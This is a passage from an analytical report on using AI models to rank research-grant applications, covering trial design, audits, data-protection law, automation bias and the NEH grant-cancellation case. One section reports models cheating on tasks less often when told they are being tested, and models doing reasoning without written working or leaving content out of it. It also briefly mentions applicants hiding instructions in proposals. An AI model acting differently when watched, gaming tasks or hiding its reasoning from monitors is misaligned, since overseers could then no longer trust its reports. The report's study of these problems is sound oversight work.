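4. The funder makes 60 extra awards in each half, drawn at random from the 1,482 applications ranked below the lottery.
5. When the projects end, experts score the results without knowing which method selected each project.

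Because the split is random, the two halves differ only by chance, so the funder can compare the 390 winners in one half with the 390 in the other. If the AI allocator's winners do clearly better, the allocator is the better method for that call.

The extra awards make it possible to estimate how many good projects the AI allocator rejected. If 15 of the 60 low-ranked projects that received them turned out well, that would suggest that 25% of all its low-ranked applications would have done so (95% confidence interval 16% to 37%). That is about 370 projects, with a range of about 230 to 550. Comparing the same 60 projects with the 390 winners also tests the ranking itself, with an 80% chance of detecting a validity of 0.22 or more, according to the selection formula used for lotteries.

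The lottery separates the effect of the money from the effect of selection. Its winners and losers had similar ranks, so any later difference between them comes from the grant or from chance. With 156 winners and 156 losers across both halves, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, which makes it more informative than the New Zealand trial of 88 researchers.

The 120 extra awards would take 13% of the trial's money. This would be a significant loss to the funder only if the rankings are good, because if they are poor, those projects will be nearly as good as the others.

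The experts' scores should be the main result, because citations and later grants are poor measures of how good the research was.

### How large must the trial be?

The number of awards needed in each half is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between the halves in standard deviations of project quality. For a difference of 0.2, this gives about 390. The table also shows how much better one ranking's validity would have to be to produce each difference when the funder supports the top 20%.

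| Difference in results (standard deviations) | Gap in validity | Awards in each half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | about 6,280 |

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is large. If human scores predict results only as well as NIH scores predict citations, a panel beats a lottery by just 0.13 standard deviations, and a trial with 390 awards in each half would fail to detect that difference more than half the time. Finding no difference between AI and human ranking would therefore be weak evidence that they are equally good. A small funder like CRANE, which had money for about a dozen full-size awards, can't run such a trial alone.

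A different design would need fewer awards. The AI allocator and the panel both rank every application, without seeing each other's rankings. The funder supports the applications both would choose and a random half of those only one would choose. Any difference in results between the two methods comes from these disputed applications. If the rankings share 31% of their winners, as in the earlier table, an overall difference of 0.2 becomes 0.29 among the disputed applications. Detecting it takes about 190 disputed awards on each side and some 2,700 applications in total. But people must review every application, so the AI doesn't save them any work during the trial. The design also still needs some extra awards for applications that both would reject.

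### Rare successes and slow results

Citations vary so much between grants that they are a poor main outcome for a trial. In the NIH data, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is 115 citations, or 39% of an average grant's total. A trial would need about 6,100 awards in each group to detect a 10% difference in citations.

Breakthroughs are even harder to measure because they are rare. If 1% of projects lead to one, 390 awards will produce about four. An AI allocator that doubled the rate to 2% would be extremely valuable, but a trial would need about 2,300 awards in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Converting citations to percentiles makes the results less noisy, but a paper that founds a new field then scores barely higher than one that is merely successful.

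The delay may be a worse problem than the size. If a funder invited applications in 2027 for three-year grants, most projects would finish in 2031. Two years of citations for the last papers might not be available until 2034, by which time the model that ranked the applications would be long out of date.

Facilities could get an answer much sooner. A neutron source could set aside 20 experiments in each cycle for requests chosen at random from those it would normally reject. After four cycles, or about two years, it would have 80 results, and it could check within months whether each experiment had produced usable data. These results would fill the main gap in the Oak Ridge study, which had papers only from accepted proposals. An AI that allocated beam time well might still allocate five-year grants badly, but if it failed with beam time, that would be a good reason not to try it on grants.

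### How an audit goes out of date

The UK test shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. Thelwall, Yusuf and colleagues used proposals from 2023 and a model they chose in November 2025, and their results appeared in September 2026. By then, a funder would probably be considering a newer model and would certainly be receiving different proposals.

A new version of a model can change many funding decisions even if it ranks proposals much as the old one did. If the two versions' rankings have a correlation of 0.9 and the funder supports the top fifth of proposals, about a quarter of the funded proposals will be different. The new version may be better, but an audit of the old version can't show that.

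The live trial would test the AI allocator on proposals written when applicants had only a one-in-two chance of facing it. If the funder then used AI for every application, applicants would have more reason to tailor their proposals to it, and its ranking could get worse even if the model stayed the same. According to The Open University, an 18-month project called TRUST-AI-PR, whose partners include "la Caixa", will develop tests of how well AI-assisted review resists manipulation, starting in December 2026. Such tests will need regular updates as applicants find new ways to manipulate the review.

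A funder can detect changes in how the model scores by keeping a secret set of old proposals, some with planted flaws, and scoring them again whenever the model changes. This won't reveal new tricks that applicants use to raise their scores, so the funder also needs to have people review a new random sample of proposals in every funding call.

Outside auditors should be able to repeat the original ranking. For that they need:

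- a frozen copy of the model, or guaranteed access to the exact version, with its settings
- the full instructions, and the software that converted applications to text
- every application, including the rejected ones, in the form the model received
- the scores from every run, including runs that the funder discarded, and the order in which the model compared proposals
- a dated record of each human change to the ranking, and of each lottery draw

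An open-weight model makes this easier because the funder can store it indefinitely. A company can withdraw a commercial model that it runs on its own servers, so the contract would have to guarantee access until the funded projects have results. Applications are confidential, but funders could let researchers work inside a secure computer system, as UKRI has already done.

### What if the model knows it is a test?

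Advanced models often suspect that they are being tested. In Anthropic's audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises the company for saying very little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

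Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. An auditor who had tested only Fable 5.1 would have wrongly concluded that test awareness didn't matter.

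Neither source concerns grant proposals, so the effect on an AI allocator's scores is uncertain. A model might treat applicants more fairly when it notices two proposals that differ only in a name. An auditor can measure this effect by having the model score the same proposals with and without a line announcing an audit. An even safer approach is to mix the altered proposals with real applications during a live call and make the changes believable. Replacing acronyms with random letters, for example, would reveal the test.

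Reading an AI allocator's explanations isn't enough to show whether it is any good. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. One of these is the need to reason in writing. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026),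 written reasoning will probably become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything down could probably score a short proposal the same way, then write a plausible justification. This doesn't mean its explanations are usually false, and human reviewers' comments don't always match their scores either. But an auditor shouldn't accept "weak feasibility" as the reason for a low score just because the AI allocator gave it. Rescoring the proposal after changing one detail gives better evidence. If the score rises when only the university's name changes, feasibility was not the whole reason.

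## Who answers for the decision, and can people oversee it?

An AI allocator's explanation for rejecting a proposal may not be the real reason, so the applicant needs a person or organisation to answer for the decision. Funders' published rules on AI rarely specify who that is, and mainly cover how individual reviewers may use chatbots.

### What may reviewers do with AI?

The ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers from leaving the understanding or evaluation of a proposal to AI. They may not have it summarise a proposal so they can skip reading it, draft a review for them to edit, or check whether their own review has missed something important. The ban applies even to a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer and sends nothing to anyone else.

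The table compares these rules with those in NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023), UKRI's policy and the Australian Research Council's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the ARC’s grants programs* (2026).

| Funder | Reviewers may | Reviewers may not |
|---|---|---|
| ERC | Polish or translate a report, look up background on the topic | Have AI understand or evaluate the proposal |
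| NIH | Ask permission to use accessibility tools | Use generative AI to analyse or critique an application |
| NSF | Give AI tools public information | Upload any part of a proposal to a tool NSF has not approved |
| UKRI | Refine the language of a report | Enter any part of the application, or speculate about whether the applicant used AI |
| Australian Research Council | Correct grammar, spelling, formatting and readability | Use AI to help form an opinion of the application |

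Some of these rules protect confidentiality, and others reserve judgement for people. A secure tool can solve the confidentiality problem. NSF's notice is mostly about confidentiality, and *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the agency had approved no tools at the time. If NSF approved one, the notice would not stop a reviewer from asking it for a score. An ERC reviewer still could not ask for a score, even with a secure tool. NIH cited confidentiality as the reason for its ban but worded it to cover all analysis by generative AI, and NIH (2026) repeated the ban in May.

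The Australian Research Council banned reviewers from using AI in 2023, after applicants complained that chatbots had written some of their reviews. One review ended with the words "regenerate response", apparently copied from a chatbot, and disappeared from the assessment after a complaint, according to Research Professional News' *Use of generative artificial intelligence by grant assessors could “compromise integrity”*. The council has allowed reviewers to use AI for help with language since April 2026, but it removes assessments on suspicion of improper use alone. This protects applicants from careless reviewers, but it could also discard an honest review that reads like a chatbot's.

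### What may the funder do?

In June 2026, seven British organisations, including UKRI and Wellcome, said in the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement* that they "do not use generative AI tools to make funding decisions". They said that human oversight underpins their final decisions, but that they may use secure generative AI tools to "process" applications.

The promise is open to interpretation. The statement doesn't define "processing" or explain whether an early rejection counts as a funding decision. It defines generative AI as tools that create new content, so a program that only sorts proposals into classes, like the one at "la Caixa", arguably falls outside the definition. The statement doesn't mention networks such as CRANE, which distribute a funder's money to others. Any signatory can go further than the joint position if it says so openly.

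A UKRI reviewer who asks a secure model to summarise an application therefore breaks the rules, while UKRI's staff may be allowed to do the same. There is a reasonable case for this difference, because a funder can choose one tool, test it and record what it did, but can't know what thousands of reviewers are using at home. That case depends on the funder actually testing the tool and keeping records, and UKRI's policy on generative AI doesn't require either for its own tools.

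### Is it legal to let a machine decide?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, all of which require safeguards. The ERC is an EU body, so it comes under a separate regulation with a very similar article.

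It is unsettled whether this covers a rejected grant application. Losing a fellowship that would have paid someone's salary for five years looks significant, while losing a few hours of beam time that the team can request again within the year probably doesn't. Many grants also go to a university instead of a person, so a funder could argue that the decision is not about an individual, although the scores may depend heavily on the applicant's CV.

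Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argue that the "la Caixa" Foundation's system complies with Article 22 because experts can overrule it. This is the developers' own reading of the law, but experts have overruled the system on more than a third of the proposals it flagged, which supports their argument.

A funder whose staff nearly always followed the AI would be in a weaker position. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a supplier's score could count as the decision even if a programme officer signs the rejection letter. The case was about loans, so a court might treat grants differently.

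The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with more permissive rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation that makes a significant decision about someone solely by machine must tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If CRANE's rejections counted as significant decisions about individuals, its applicants were entitled to these safeguards without having to protest.

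Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. How much involvement is meaningful is still open to argument. The government can settle particular cases by regulation, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) notes that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

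The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI uses it lists as high-risk. The list does not mention research grants, and its closest entries cover AI that selects people for jobs, decides who gets into education, or determines eligibility for essential public benefits. Scoring applicants for a salaried fellowship or a doctoral place might fall under one of the first two, but scoring a university's project grant probably would not. Until a court or regulator decides, a cautious funder could treat AI scoring of fellowship applicants as high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027.

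If the Act did apply, the funder would need human overseers who could disregard or reverse the AI system's output. They would also have to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny.

### Is a human check enough?

People often follow biased AI advice even when they would have decided fairly without it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one race, participants favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time.

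Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside ratings, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

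Neither experiment involved research proposals. Reviewers with strong opinions about their own field might resist bad advice better than these participants did. But a radiologist can look for a visible abnormality, whereas someone checking a "novelty" score has nothing so definite to compare it with.

According to A&O Shearman, the ICO asked more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. Workload is one likely reason. A programme officer who has one 40-hour week to review 600 applications can spend an average of four minutes on each.

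A better check would be independent, with the person reading the proposal and recording an opinion before seeing the AI system's recommendation. But this takes about as long as an ordinary review, so the funder loses most of the time savings that made AI attractive.

Most checks also cover only rejections. This makes sense for triage, because reviewers can still turn down the proposals that pass, but it fails when the AI ranking decides who gets the money. Suppose an AI allocator funds 200 of 1,000 proposals, and its scores have a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' ratings, as Gemma 3 27B's did in the UK test. About 62 of the funded proposals would be among the reviewers' top 200. The other 138 would take the place of proposals in the reviewers' top 200, which would be rejected.

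If people checked every rejection and found half of those 138, they would have 69 more proposals to fund and no money for them, because nobody would have checked the 138 doubtful awards. An applicant who had successfully tailored a proposal to the AI reviewer, or hidden an instruction in it, would be among the winners and so escape the check. The funder therefore also needs people to read a random sample of the approvals before it announces the results.

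### A signature without a decision

The best-documented failure of human oversight in grant-making occurred in the United States in April 2025, when the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded. A lawsuit revealed how officials had chosen which grants to cancel, and in May 2026 the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) ruled the cancellations unlawful.

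Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, ran the process. One of them gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He did not define DEI, and he asked for answers of under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, a whaling museum and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany.

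The court found no evidence that either official had meaningfully reviewed these answers. Neither the official who used ChatGPT nor the government could name a case in which he disagreed with it and spared the grant. By the court's count, the government cancelled 1,057 grants because they had been identified as related to DEI, so a reviewer who disagreed with 1% of the labels would have spared about ten. A funder could likewise check how often its own staff overrule an AI system. If the system is known to make mistakes and they almost never overrule it, they are probably not checking its answers.

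NEH's acting chairman objected to some of the cancellations, but the DOGE officials, who had not checked for mistakes, overruled him. The court called his signature on the cancellation letters a "fig leaf". He had not written them and did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT.

Government lawyers suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any bias in the labels. The court replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Officials had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the government was responsible for all of it.

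The case is a limited guide to AI ranking. It concerned existing grants, which are easier to defend in court than rejected applications. The judge based the ruling on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority, so the cancellations might have been just as unlawful if people had written every label. The free-speech rules restrict only governments, so a private foundation would not face the same claim. Other courts need not follow a trial court's ruling, but its reasoning about who answers for a tool's output would be hard to avoid elsewhere.

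### How responsibility moves to the funder

In ordinary review, many people share responsibility. Reviewers answer for their reports, panels for their rankings, and the funder for choosing both. If AI does the ranking, people who may never read a proposal make most of the important choices beforehand. Someone at the funder picks the model, writes the instructions, sets the cutoff and decides how many minutes each check may take. The supplier decides what data to train the model on and when to update it.

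The handbook by Newman-Griffis and colleagues counts the people, data and procedures around a model as part of the AI system. This definition is useful for assigning blame. If an officer approves a bad rejection after being given only four minutes to review it, whoever set that limit is partly at fault. A contract can make the supplier pay for its mistakes, but the applicant dealt with the funder and should be able to hold it to account without first working out which company's software caused the error.

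Some duties belong to the funder rather than to reviewers. Trattner and LaRosa point out that a series of defensible decisions about single applications can leave a whole area of research unable to compete, and that no individual panel can fix this. A funder that ranks all its applications with one model has less excuse for missing such a pattern, because it has all the scores in one place.

*Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (2026), an article by the consultancy Technopolis Group, distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines it. In it, Almeida argues that public funding also steers technology and regional development, so someone has to be responsible for that direction as well as for each award. The distinction is sound, but the NEH case, in which the DOGE official called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", shows that an organisation's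 own description of its process can't establish which kind of AI it has.

### What does an applicant need in order to appeal?

Applicants can't object to an AI decision they don't know about, so they need to be told. A call for proposals that says AI "may" be used is too vague. The rejection letter should state whether AI scored the proposal, whether the score decided the outcome, and whether a person read the proposal before it was rejected.

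Applicants also need reasons they can challenge. The model's written justification for its score may be misleading, so the funder should disclose the score, the cutoff, the criteria, and which parts of the application the model received. An applicant could then show, for example, that the software had dropped a table containing the sample sizes. This requires the funder to keep records. In the NEH case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered a fuller search, and these showed how officials had chosen the grants. Few rejected applicants could afford a lawsuit to obtain such records.

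Finally, an appeal needs a fresh reading by someone who has not seen the AI score. Funders commonly let applicants appeal against faulty procedure but not against reviewers' scientific judgement, on the grounds that qualified experts have already assessed the proposal. That reason does not apply if no expert has done so.

Such appeals would take much less time than checking every rejection. If AI rejected 500 proposals and a fifth of the applicants appealed, two people spending 20 minutes each on every appeal would need about 67 hours in total, compared with 333 hours for all 500. The funder would also have to hold back some money to fund successful appeals. But confident applicants with experienced colleagues are probably more likely to appeal, so they would benefit more than others. Appeals also wouldn't catch proposals that were approved by mistake, which is another reason to check a sample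 of the approvals.

Since 19 June 2026, UK organisations have also had to follow a statutory procedure for data protection complaints, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. This may help an applicant find out how a funder used their data, but it gives them no right to a second opinion on the science.

### Is judging merit a human duty?

Several funders think people should remain responsible for judging proposals. The ERC says, "Assessing scientific merit and forming judgment are human responsibilities", however secure the software is. The Australian Research Council (2026) and Australia's main medical research funder jointly stated in April that responsibility, expert judgement and decisions must remain with people. The Research on Research Institute's handbook, *Funding by Algorithm*, opens by rejecting automated funding decisions.

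One argument for this view is that applicants are owed the attention of someone who understands the work. An Australian researcher who suspected that a chatbot had written a review told Research Professional News (2023) that it was bland and contained no opinions. "Assessors are asked to give you an opinion as an expert," said the researcher, who thought the assessor should have declined the job instead. A person can also be questioned about a judgement, change it in response to a good argument, and lose some reputation if it was careless.

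But many applicants don't get this attention now. At UKRI, applications have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants has halved, according to Chemistry World. If the two figures cover the same schemes, the success rate has fallen by about 72%. In the United States, an NSF memo describes a backlog of unreviewed proposals, cancelled panels and far fewer staff after a 43-day government shutdown. It lets programme officers speed up decisions and avoid excessive demands on outside reviewers, though NSF promises to keep external review. A human decision is not very good if the applicant waits most of a year for it and it rests on three hurried reports that barely agree.

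A ban can also lead reviewers to hide that they delegate to AI. Wilsdon expects reviewers to use the same AI agents as applicants, Times Higher Education reports. If some already do so in breach of the rules, their funders are relying on untested AI reviewers with unknown instructions, and applicants are not told and cannot appeal. Open use of one tested system would be easier to supervise.

These are strong reasons to change how proposals are reviewed, but weaker reasons to let an AI allocate resources. Limiting applications and having applicants review each other's proposals also reduce the overload, and people still make the judgements.

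The duty to judge can't mean that a person must settle every case, or lotteries would violate it. When the British Academy draws lots, it tells the losers that their proposals were good enough and that they were unlucky. A funder that rejects proposals because an AI ranked them lower is claiming that they were worse than others, so it should have someone who has read each one and is prepared to defend that claim.
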